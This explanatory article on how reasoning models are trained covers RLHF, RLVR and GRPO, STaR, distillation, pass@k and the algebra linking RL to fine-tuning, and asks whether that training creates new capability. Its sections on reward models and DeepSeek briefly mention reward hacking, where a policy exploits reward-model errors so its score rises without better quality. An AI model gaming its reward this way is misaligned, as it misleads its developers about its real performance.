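# Training on chain-of-thought reasoning: a new capability, or the same shaping applied to intermediate steps

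## The training methods and the two accounts of them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are the best-known early examples. Developers make such a model by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model, which means training it further after its first, general stage of training. In this case they train it on long written solutions, mostly ones that ended in a correct answer. Almost everyone agrees that this makes models better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what kind of change it is. On the new-capability account, the training gives a model abilities different in kind from those that earlier fine-tuning gave. On the same-shaping account, it does what fine-tuning has always done, making some of the model's existing behaviour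 more likely and some less likely, but now applies to the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

### From a base model to human feedback

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In pretraining, developers use a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that actually follows. The result is called a base model. It generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating.

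A base model therefore already gives some probability to every possible solution of a problem. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the solution's tokens, each computed from everything before it. Most of these products are extremely small. The sum of the products for all solutions with the right answer is p, the model's chance of getting the problem right in one attempt. Much of the dispute is about the starting value of p and how training changes it.

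Base models continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add five more questions, as on an exam paper. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of each response, token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is small and carefully chosen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was SFT on about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations supplied by a team of about 40 contractors.

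Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the rest. It is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score r. The loss for one pair is

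−log σ( r(prompt, winner) − r(prompt, loser) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus becomes the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response. In the last stage the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters to raise the expected value of

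r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_SFT the model after SFT. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It grows as the policy drifts from π_SFT, and is included because a strongly optimized policy finds responses that score well through the reward model's mistakes. PPO also needs another network, a critic, to predict the reward, so that a response is credited only with its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the prediction.

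### Reasoning traces and automatic checks

Nothing described so far requires a model to write out its reasoning. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A few worked examples in the prompt, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", are often enough to produce one without further training. The steps become part of the text from which the model computes its answer, and a longer trace means the network runs more times before it answers.

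Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) combines traces and rewards. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented fine-tuning recipe. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function returns a fixed positive number (10 in that report) if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a school mathematics problem, it compares the last number in the response with the answer key. For a programming problem, it can run the code against test cases. Such a check gives an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores the individual steps, which usually requires a second trained model to judge them.

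### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most often used for RLVR. GRPO drops PPO's critic, which predicts the reward, and instead uses the average reward of several sampled attempts at the same problem.

Take the problem "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408, and suppose that the model writes eight traces, three of which end in 408. The checker gives 1 to each of those three and 0 to each of the other five. The advantage of trace i is its reward minus the mean of the group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

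Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈) ) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct trace therefore gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero.

Now the parameters change. For every token in every trace, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to the probability it had when the model wrote the trace. It then maximises the average of

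min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

less a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. At the start ρ is 1, and the effect is to push up the tokens of correct traces with weight 1.29 and to push down the tokens of wrong ones with weight 0.77. The clipping limits how far this goes in one round. With ε at 0.2, for instance, there is nothing more to gain from a token in a correct trace once its probability has risen by a fifth.

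Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. One of the three correct traces might compute 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then add them to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the update reinforces both. A wrong trace might get both products right (340 and 68) and make a mistake only in the addition, and the update then makes the correct products less likely along with the mistake. Over many problems these errors in credit should mostly average out, because correct steps lead to correct answers more often than incorrect ones do, but nothing corrects them within a single group. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and the later ones.

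If all eight traces had been wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The same is true of eight correct traces, and the variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards both kinds of group. When only one of the eight is correct, that trace gets an advantage of about +2.65, so the update reinforces rare successes most strongly.

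*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 16 traces for each of 32 questions at every training step, over 10,400 steps. That makes more than five million traces, each limited to 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after that.

GRPO only raises or lowers the probability of traces that the model itself produced. But the model uses the same parameters that make "17 × 4 = 68" more probable here in every other problem that involves multiplication, so training on the eight traces also affects its output on those problems. People on both sides of the dispute can accept this description. They disagree about how far the effect spreads and whether what it produces on other problems should be called new.

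### What "training on successful traces" covers

"Training on chain-of-thought reasoning" covers at least four practices. It matters which one a claim is about, because the reasoning traces come from quite different sources.

The most direct method is SFT on solutions that people wrote. Such solutions may contain steps that the model would hardly ever have produced by itself. They are also expensive, and this was the complaint that led Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, to have the model write its own training data. Their procedure, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a set of problems with known answers but without worked solutions, and goes like this:

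1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write a trace and an answer for every problem in the set.
2. Keep the traces whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and let it try again. If the new trace reaches the answer, keep the trace and delete the hint, as though the model had found the solution unaided.
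4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
5. Write the next round of traces with the fine-tuned model, and repeat until performance levels off.

Without the third step, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, this is plain success-filtered SFT, which samples a model's own traces, keeps those with correct answers, and fine-tunes the model on them. They added the hint because a problem the model cannot solve contributes no trace, so the plain form gives no training on the problems where help is needed. GRPO has the same gap when all eight attempts fail. The hint fills this gap, but a trace written towards a known answer may be more a justification than a derivation. Filtering by answer already has a weaker version of this problem, because it relies on the assumption that traces with correct answers are better traces. Each round also restarts from the original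 pretrained model to avoid overfitting.

RLVR and success-filtered SFT both use the model's own attempts and a check of their answers. In practice, RLVR is "on-policy", meaning that it samples fresh traces from the model as it changes, while STaR works through a whole batch from one frozen model. RLVR also makes failed traces less likely, which STaR simply discards. How fundamental these differences are depends on the methods' objectives, and Zelikman and colleagues themselves presented STaR as an approximation to a reinforcement-learning objective.

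Distillation is fine-tuning on traces that a stronger model wrote. It works the same way as SFT on human-written solutions, and here too the steps may lie well outside what the student model would have written. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* sorts DeepSeek's models by training method. R1-Zero was trained from a base model with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled models, which started from other companies' Llama and Qwen models, had SFT on data from R1 and no reinforcement learning for the reasoning part. R1 had SFT on a few thousand starting examples, then RLVR, then success-filtered SFT together with other data, and then a further round of reinforcement learning that included rewards from models of human preference. A claim about what reinforcement learning does to a model is therefore much easier to test on R1-Zero than on R1.

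### Where the contrast with RLHF can lie

RLHF is already reinforcement learning, so it is wrong to describe the change, as some do, as a move from imitation to reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used PPO to train a policy against a reward in 2022, and *Tulu 3* describes the RLVR objective as very similar to the standard RLHF one. In both methods, the model reads one prompt, writes one complete response, and receives one score for it. The methods may still differ in the source of the reward, the length of the text it covers, or the result of the training.

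The source of the reward does differ, and the difference matters. A reward model estimates what people like, and training can exploit its errors. The DeepSeek team said they kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training for this reason. In their experience, large-scale reinforcement learning with such models invites reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in quality. An answer key is harder to exploit and allows far more optimisation before this happens. But the distinction is not sharp. In *DeepSeekMath*, the GRPO runs used a learned reward model trained on labels that came from checking answers. In *Tulu 3*, the verifiable rewards covered instructions about the form of a response as well as mathematics, and a constraint on form may require very little reasoning.

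The definition of RLVR doesn't set a length beyond which training on a trace counts as something else. The RLVR runs in *Tulu 3* allowed responses of one or two thousand tokens, much like its runs with a preference reward. R1-Zero was also trained with RLVR, and its limit was at least sixteen times higher.

That leaves the result, and the two accounts are mostly claims about the result.

### The two accounts at their strongest

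The DeepSeek team made the boldest version of the new-capability claim. They hypothesised that human-written solutions limit a model to human ways of solving problems, and that rewarding only the final answer leaves it free to find others. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this kind of training with "the emergence of novel reasoning capabilities", including self-reflection, verification and changes of strategy, which nobody explicitly taught the model. The claim draws on the precedent of game-playing systems for Go and Atari, which found new strategies through reinforcement learning. The precedent is suggestive, but those systems did not start from a model trained on much of the internet, so there was less doubt about where their strategies came from.

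Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They grant that RLVR may bring no new knowledge, but argue that improvements on individual steps multiply across a problem. Suppose a problem takes five steps in a row and the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model solves the problem with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, or about once in six attempts. Training has then brought the problem within practical reach without adding any new step. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by the chance of solving the particular problem. The training signal can come from easier problems that share the hard problem's steps,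 which answers the objection that reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from where the model always fails.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, take a position between the two accounts. In a blog post they concede that much reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards only concentrates probability on solutions that the model could already produce, at least where traces are short and the training problems narrow. They argue that it does more when it teaches a model to chain its skills. Many base models are better at checking a solution than at producing one. For these models, a trace with repeated attempts and checks is more likely to end correctly than one with a single attempt, so training reinforces it, and later traces contain more rounds of attempts and checks. The base model would almost never have written the whole sequence, even though it already had the skill for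 each step.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), the main defenders of the same-shaping account, argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reasoning paths of RLVR-trained models already lie within the base model's distribution, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Much of the support for this view comes from how GRPO works. It rewards only traces that the model samples, so a solution that is never sampled never gains probability. On this account, training sharpens the model by shifting probability towards solutions already available to it. The trained model can then solve in one attempt problems that previously took many, which is a useful gain in efficiency. A year before *DeepSeek-R1*, the same company's *DeepSeekMath* gave much the same explanation of its own results, attributing the improvement to bringing forward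 correct answers already among the model's candidates "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

Neither source claims that this holds for reinforcement learning in general. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that its training recipe may be the cause, because it reused questions from the earlier SFT stage and relied on simple sampling. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current RLVR methods. They also exempt distillation, which they think can give the student patterns from the teacher that it lacked. Their account therefore covers only training on a model's own traces.

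### Pass@k, and what "could already do" means

The main evidence of Yue and colleagues is that base models catch up with trained ones given enough attempts, and the measure they use is pass@k: the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

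Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark. With k = 1, the average is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, it comes close to coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

For the five-step problem above, where the untrained model's p is 0.0024, the formula gives a pass@1 of about a quarter of one per cent, a pass@128 of 27 per cent, and a pass@1024 of 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model when p is below about 0.023, a bound they derive from seeing no success in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues allow up to 1,024 attempts on some problems and count one success as enough. The untrained model therefore cannot solve this problem by the first standard, but very probably can by the second. Part of the disagreement between the two camps is about where to set the threshold, which no experiment will settle.

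Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would hit on a correct solution, so "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only if the threshold for k is small enough to sample in practice. In mathematics, a wrong trace can also reach the right answer by luck, which becomes more likely with more attempts.

### Four questions in place of one

"Different in kind" conflates several possible differences: in the training objective, in the set of problems the model can solve, in the mechanisms inside the network, and in the computation used at answer time. For mechanisms, the question is whether training builds new ones or makes old ones fire more reliably. For computation, a model that writes ten times as many tokens runs its network ten times as often, and its better answers might come from that extra computation rather than from any improvement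 per token.

| Question | New-capability account | Same-shaping account |
|---|---|---|
| Is the objective different? | It need not be. What counts is that a reward for the answer alone leaves the steps free. | No. It is the RLHF objective with a checker in place of the reward model. |
| Can the model solve problems it could not solve before? | Yes. On some problems it stays ahead of the base model at any affordable k. | No. The base model catches up as k grows. |
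| Are there new internal mechanisms? | Yes, for instance for checking and revising, or for joining skills together. | No. The same mechanisms come into play more often and more reliably. |
| Does the gain come from extra computation at answer time? | In part, but the model had to learn to use it, and should go on improving with traces longer than those in training. | Largely. A base model with the same number of tokens and a good prompt should recover much of the gain. |

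No single author has endorsed every answer in a column, and the third row in particular is inferred from what each side holds about behaviour. One example can also get different answers in different rows. The five-step example of Wang and colleagues gets a yes in the second row, by their threshold, but gives no reason to expect a yes in the third. It is a new capability if the question is what a model can be relied on to do, and the old shaping if the question is what the training put into the network.

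## How far the training objectives are the same

Of the four possible differences, the one in the objective is the easiest to settle, because much of the answer is algebra. For a single small update, reinforcement learning on a model's own traces is exactly equivalent to SFT on the successful ones, apart from the size of the step. A blunt defender of the same-shaping account might claim that the two are equivalent in general, but this is only partly true over a whole training run, and even where it is true, it implies less than one might think.

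### A single update

Fix a problem. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes trace y, and let r(y) be 1 if the trace ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then the same thing as the chance of success, p = Σ r(y) π(y). Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over traces from the model, so one can estimate it by sampling traces, then raise the log-probability of the correct ones. This is REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on.

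Success-filtered SFT samples traces too, but trains only on the correct ones. A trace y turns up in the filtered set with probability π⁺(y) = r(y) π(y) / p, and the gradient of the average log-probability of that set is

Σ π⁺(y) ∇log π(y) = (1/p) Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇p / p

So the reward gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by p. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this identity for sequences of decisions in general.

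Suppose the model can write only three traces and has one adjustable number (a logit) for each, which it exponentiates and normalises to get the probabilities. Two of the traces are correct, and their probabilities add up to p = 0.4. The derivative of p with respect to a trace's logit is π(y) × (r(y) − p). The SFT gradient for the same logit is the trace's share of the filtered set minus its current probability.

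| Trace | Probability | Reward gradient | Share of filtered set | SFT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B (correct) | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.60 |

Each reward gradient is 0.4 times the SFT gradient beside it.

The identity concerns whole traces, but it also implies something about the steps. In Russo's formulation, the target of success-filtered SFT is the probability that the model chose a given token, given that the trace went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

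new probability = old probability × (chance of success after the token) / (chance of success before it)

In the 17 × 24 example, suppose the model writes 68 or 58 after "17 × 4 =" with probability 0.5 each. It goes on to the correct answer 80 per cent of the time from 68, and 10 per cent of the time from 58, when a later error cancels this one. The chance of success before the token is 0.45, so the target gives 68 a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89, and 58 the other 0.11. A reward for the answer alone therefore shapes the individual steps, even though GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. The probabilities change little when the choice has little effect on success. With success rates of 0.505 and 0.495, taken from an example of Russo's, they move from 0.5 each to 0.505 and 0.495.

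Nothing in this formula refers to reasoning. It would hold just as well for a one-line reply that a user approves or rejects.

### Many updates

Suppose a developer samples a large set of traces once, filters it, and trains on it until training converges. The target probabilities stay at 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so A and B settle at their starting ratio of 1:3.

Suppose instead that the developer draws a new sample after every small step. B's logit at first rises three times as fast as A's, even though both traces always earn the same reward. This makes B more frequent in the next sample, which widens the gap again. If the steps are very small and follow the gradient exactly, the ratio A:B is about 1:8 when p reaches 0.9 and about 1:24 at 0.99, and it keeps moving in B's favour.

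The drift comes from the resampling rather than the reward. SFT that refilters after every step has the same gradient direction as reinforcement learning, so in this example it takes the same path at a different speed. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that the objective doesn't require the drift either. The ideal update they derive, which best trades expected reward against distance from the current model, multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor. That would keep A and B at 1:3, whereas gradient steps on logits change the ratio.

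Sampling noise makes this worse. A batch of eight traces misses A 43 per cent of the time, and B then gets all the reinforcement. Huang and colleagues isolate this effect by giving every trace a reward of 1, so that there is nothing to learn. They prove, under a condition on the curvature, that the model's entropy (the spread of its outputs) still falls on average. More generally, most of the gradient in on-policy training comes from sequences that are already probable, as *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) describes. The same-shaping account would lead one to expect this narrowing, though it is a by-product of how people train these models rather than a requirement of the reward.

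### Which problems count most

With a single problem, the factor p only changes the size of the step. With many problems it matters more, because p differs between them. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what several algorithms maximise when the reward is 0 or 1. In each case it is an increasing function of p, averaged over the problems. The slope of the function is the weight that a problem gets:

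| Method | Function of p | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success-filtered SFT, resampled at every step | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |

GRPO's odd-looking function comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group, which is small when nearly all the traces fail or nearly all succeed. The figures in the table are for very large samples. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the correction for filtering N traces per problem. With eight traces, the weight of 100 in the table shrinks to about 8, because most groups then contain no success.

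Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. If the model is flexible enough, all of them have the same maximum, at which every answer is correct. But training may not reach that maximum. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares REINFORCE with a method close to the log p row on image classification, where the correct labels are known and ordinary supervised training can serve as a benchmark. When initial success rates were low, REINFORCE made no progress, while the other method, given enough samples, closely matched supervised training.

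Song and colleagues base a training system on this similarity. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on general text, worked solutions to puzzles, and its own successful traces, using one weighted likelihood loss for all three. With the same amount of computation, mixing these sources gave better accuracy and coverage on the puzzles than the usual sequence of stages. In their view, the stages differ in which data they use and when, while the learning rule can stay the same.

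### Wrong traces and stale traces

GRPO also gives wrong traces a negative advantage, whereas filtering discards them. On average, this doesn't change the direction of an on-policy update, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising A and B already lowers C. With GRPO's standardised rewards, the average update in the example is (0.12, 0.37, −0.49), which is the reward gradient divided by the standard deviation. The negative advantages mainly make the estimate from a small sample less noisy. (A fixed penalty, unlike GRPO's relative one, would also give a signal from a group in which every trace failed.) *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removes such additions from GRPO. The result has the form of the SFT gradient on self-generated data, with a reward of 1 for traces that are both correct and within a length limit.

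Wrong traces do matter when the samples are stale, meaning an earlier version of the model wrote them. Some staleness is normal, since generating traces takes a lot of compute and developers like to take several training steps on each batch. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that a naive penalty on stale wrong traces gives an objective with no maximum. Training can keep increasing the objective by pushing the probability of a single wrong trace towards zero, which eventually wrecks the model. Fresh samples avoid this problem because a trace that has become very improbable no longer appears in them. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, the naive method lost a lot of accuracy as the data grew staler.

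Dropping wrong traces, as STaR does, is safe but wasteful on hard problems, where most samples are wrong. PPO and GRPO instead rely on clipping, which keeps the model close to the one that wrote the traces, so they need new traces often. Clipping doesn't require a reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds PPO's clip to ordinary SFT on long mathematical solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on benchmarks outside mathematics was 59.9 before training, 57.9 after plain SFT and 61.3 after clipped SFT. In mathematics, clipped SFT scored about one point lower than plain SFT. Some of the benefit that people credit to reinforcement learning may come from its small updates.

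Another departure from on-policy training is to give the model help while it samples, as STaR does with its hints. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that without a correction, the effective reward of a trace becomes its real reward times the ratio of its probability with help to its probability without. In their example, help raises the probability of one correct trace from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers that of another from 0.04 to 0.02, so the first trace's reward is multiplied by ten and the second's is halved. The model then learns to produce the traces that succeed with help, which may include some it would seldom have found alone.

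### SFT as reinforcement learning

The equivalence also runs in reverse. Suppose a person or a stronger model wrote the solution y*. The SFT gradient is ∇log π(y*), and one can rewrite it as an average over the model's own traces:

∇log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × ( 1[y = y*] / π(y) ) × ∇log π(y)

The bracket 1[y = y*] is 1 if y is identical to y* and 0 otherwise. SFT is thus on-policy reinforcement learning with a reward only for reproducing y* word for word, weighted by 1/π(y*). *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, trace two weaknesses of SFT to this form. SFT rewards only one path to the answer, and the weight grows without limit as π(y*) shrinks, which they say causes exploding gradients.

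The first complaint holds in the example, where SFT on A alone has the gradient (0.9, −0.3, −0.6), which pushes down B although B is correct. The second is only partly right. A trace with a very large weight is one the model would almost never sample, and the weight and the low probability cancel in the average, so the gradient on any single logit never exceeds 1 in size. But the gradient does not fade as y* becomes less probable. If the model gives y* a chance of one in a million, the SFT gradient on its logit is still about 1, while a reward for that trace would give a gradient of about a millionth.

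This difference matters more to the dispute about new capabilities than the equivalence does. It explains why Yue and colleagues could exempt distillation from their claim without contradicting themselves.

When the training set consists of correct traces from some earlier model, there is a further link. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SFT on such a set maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, and Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, restate the argument with its conditions. Let π₀ be the model that wrote the traces, p₀ its success rate, and u = π(y)/π₀(y) the factor by which training has changed a trace's probability. The new model's expected reward is the average of u × r over the traces of π₀, provided that π₀ could have written everything the new model writes. Since u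 ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u,

p ≥ p₀ × ( 1 + average of log u over the correct traces )

Training changes only one part of the right-hand side, the average of log π over the correct traces, which SFT maximises. In the example, both sides equal 0.4 at the start. Once SFT has moved the probabilities to 0.25, 0.75 and 0, u is 2.5 for both correct traces and the bound is 0.4 × (1 + log 2.5) ≈ 0.77, although the true p is 1. The bound becomes looser as the model moves further from its starting point.

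If all the probability is now on B, the expected reward is still 1, but log u for A is minus infinity, and so is the bound. SFT on a fixed set therefore penalises losing any correct trace, whereas the expected-reward objective does not. Qin and Springenberg then tighten the bound with importance weights. Their method is still a form of SFT, and they report that it scores 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students.

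Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied why reinforcement learning can do better in fine-tuning on preferences when the objectives are so close. The explanation they found most support for is that where checking an answer is simpler than producing one, a modest amount of data is enough to learn the checker. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that are best for some simple checker. That would be a real advantage, but RLHF has it too.

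### The optimum under a KL penalty

The derivations so far leave out the KL penalty, which is part of the standard objective in both RLHF and RLVR. For one problem, the task is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

over all distributions π, where π₀ is now the model before reinforcement learning. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

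r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every trace, so solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. It makes no difference where r comes from, so the formula covers RLHF and RLVR alike. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, note that PPO and GRPO approximate the gradient of this objective, while direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, fits the model to the optimum directly. As far as the objective goes, this is as good a case for the same-shaping account as one could ask for.

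With β at 0.5, the probability of each correct trace in the example, relative to the wrong one, rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. The probabilities become 0.21, 0.62 and 0.17, and the ratio of A to B is still 1:3. As β shrinks towards zero, the probabilities approach 0.25, 0.75 and 0, the target of success-filtered SFT. But some RLVR recipes drop the penalty, and then every distribution that avoids C scores equally well, including those that never produce A.

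Changing the goal from one success to pass@k does not change the form either. For that case, Matrenok and colleagues derive the same formula for the optimum, with the reward multiplied by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the success rate at the optimum. For k = 8, the multiplier is about 5.6 when p* is 0.05 and less than a millionth when p* is 0.9, so training concentrates on the hard problems. Within each problem, all correct traces still gain by the same factor.

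### What reweighting leaves open

The optimum of such training is the starting distribution with some parts enlarged, but the formula sets no limit on the enlargement. A solution with a probability of one in a million rises to about 2 per cent if β is 0.1, and to 99.8 per cent if β is 0.05. Any distribution q is the optimum for some reward, namely r(y) = β log( q(y) / π₀(y) ), as long as π₀ gives every text some probability, which language models do. Every way of training a language model therefore "only reweights the base model", including ways that would clearly teach it something, so this description does not show that the training adds nothing.

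Sampling does set a limit. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a run that draws 16 traces each time it visits the problem would need 62,500 visits, on average, to see one success. Davis and Recht state without qualification that no version of policy gradient makes progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. That is right for a single problem in isolation.

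However, a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can change its performance on others. The formula leaves this out because it treats each problem separately, as if the model kept a table with its own row of probabilities for every prompt. The untrained model solves the five-step problem of Wang and colleagues with probability 0.0024, so a group of eight traces contains a success only about 2 per cent of the time, and training on this problem directly is slow. Wang and colleagues suggest that easier problems can supply the signal. Suppose that some of these require just one such step, which the network handles with the same parameters wherever it occurs. If training on the easy problems alone raises the step's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, success on them triples. Success on the hard problem rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, which is 243 times its old value, even though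 no trace for the hard problem was rewarded.

The hard problem also becomes trainable as the step's probability rises. When that probability reaches 0.5, about 22 per cent of groups contain at least one success. On-policy training depends on the traces the current model can sample, which may be quite different from those the base model could sample at the start.

The example assumes perfect transfer between problems, but real networks may share much less, or share it in harmful ways. Models trained with SFT or RLHF also use one set of parameters for all problems, so sharing is not unique to RLVR. The argument therefore shows that an update which only reweights sampled traces can make a model solve problems it practically never solved before, but it gives no reason to think that RLVR differs from earlier fine-tuning in this respect.

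### AlphaZero's supervised loss

A model can improve through supervised learning on data it helped to generate. This matters for a related objection, that if RLVR is close to SFT on the model's own outputs, the model is only imitating itself and should not get any better. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a counterexample. Its network started from random parameters. At each position in a game against itself, the program ran a tree search guided by the network, then trained the network to match the share of the search that went to each move. The loss for the choice of moves was cross-entropy, as in SFT, and a separate term trained the network to predict the winner. Every update to the policy was thus supervised learning on data that the program had made itself, and AlphaZero ended up beating Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs in the world.

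AlphaZero's training worked because search produced better targets than the network's own first guesses, by looking ahead and discarding moves that turned out badly. As the network learned from these targets, the next search started from better guesses and the targets improved again. Nobody would say the untrained network could already play chess, even though it gave every legal move some probability. Each of AlphaZero's later wins was therefore already within its initial distribution, in the same sense that a correct proof is within a base model's.

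In RLVR, a checker takes the place of AlphaZero's search. Using it to filter a model's traces also produces targets better than the model's average output, and the loop can repeat. But filtering is a much weaker source of improvement than search with self-play. AlphaZero's search produced a target at every move of every game, and self-play always gave it an opponent about as strong as itself. A checker with a fixed set of problems provides neither a target at every step nor problems that get harder as the model improves.

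## What theory says intermediate steps add

Complexity theory partly explains why writing a reasoning trace should help. A language model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of sequential computation, and the tokens it writes before the answer let it do more, however developers trained it. The algebra of the training objectives can't explain this benefit because it doesn't refer to what a trace contains. It is harder to establish what a model can learn from a reward for the final answer alone, and on that question theory gives some support to both accounts.

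### Fixed depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. The layers run in sequence, but each layer processes all positions in parallel, and each position can read from the ones before it. A network with 60 layers therefore has about 60 sequential steps in which to compute the next token, however many parts the problem has. Once the model writes a token, that token becomes part of its input. A result that took all 60 layers to compute is then available to the first layer, and the model has another 60 steps to build on it.

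Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and there is a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges all five cups. A person can track the ball by writing down its position after each instruction. Without notes, a network could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand instructions and twenty for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't use this method on long enough lists. A method that needs only a fixed number of layers may exist, but few complexity theorists expect one. A theorem that Barrington proved in 1986 implies that, if it did, TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth and gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs, could do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

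According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this limit changes with the number of steps the model may write.

| Steps written, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
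|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most what a computer with a logarithmic amount of memory can solve |
| In proportion to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| In proportion to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

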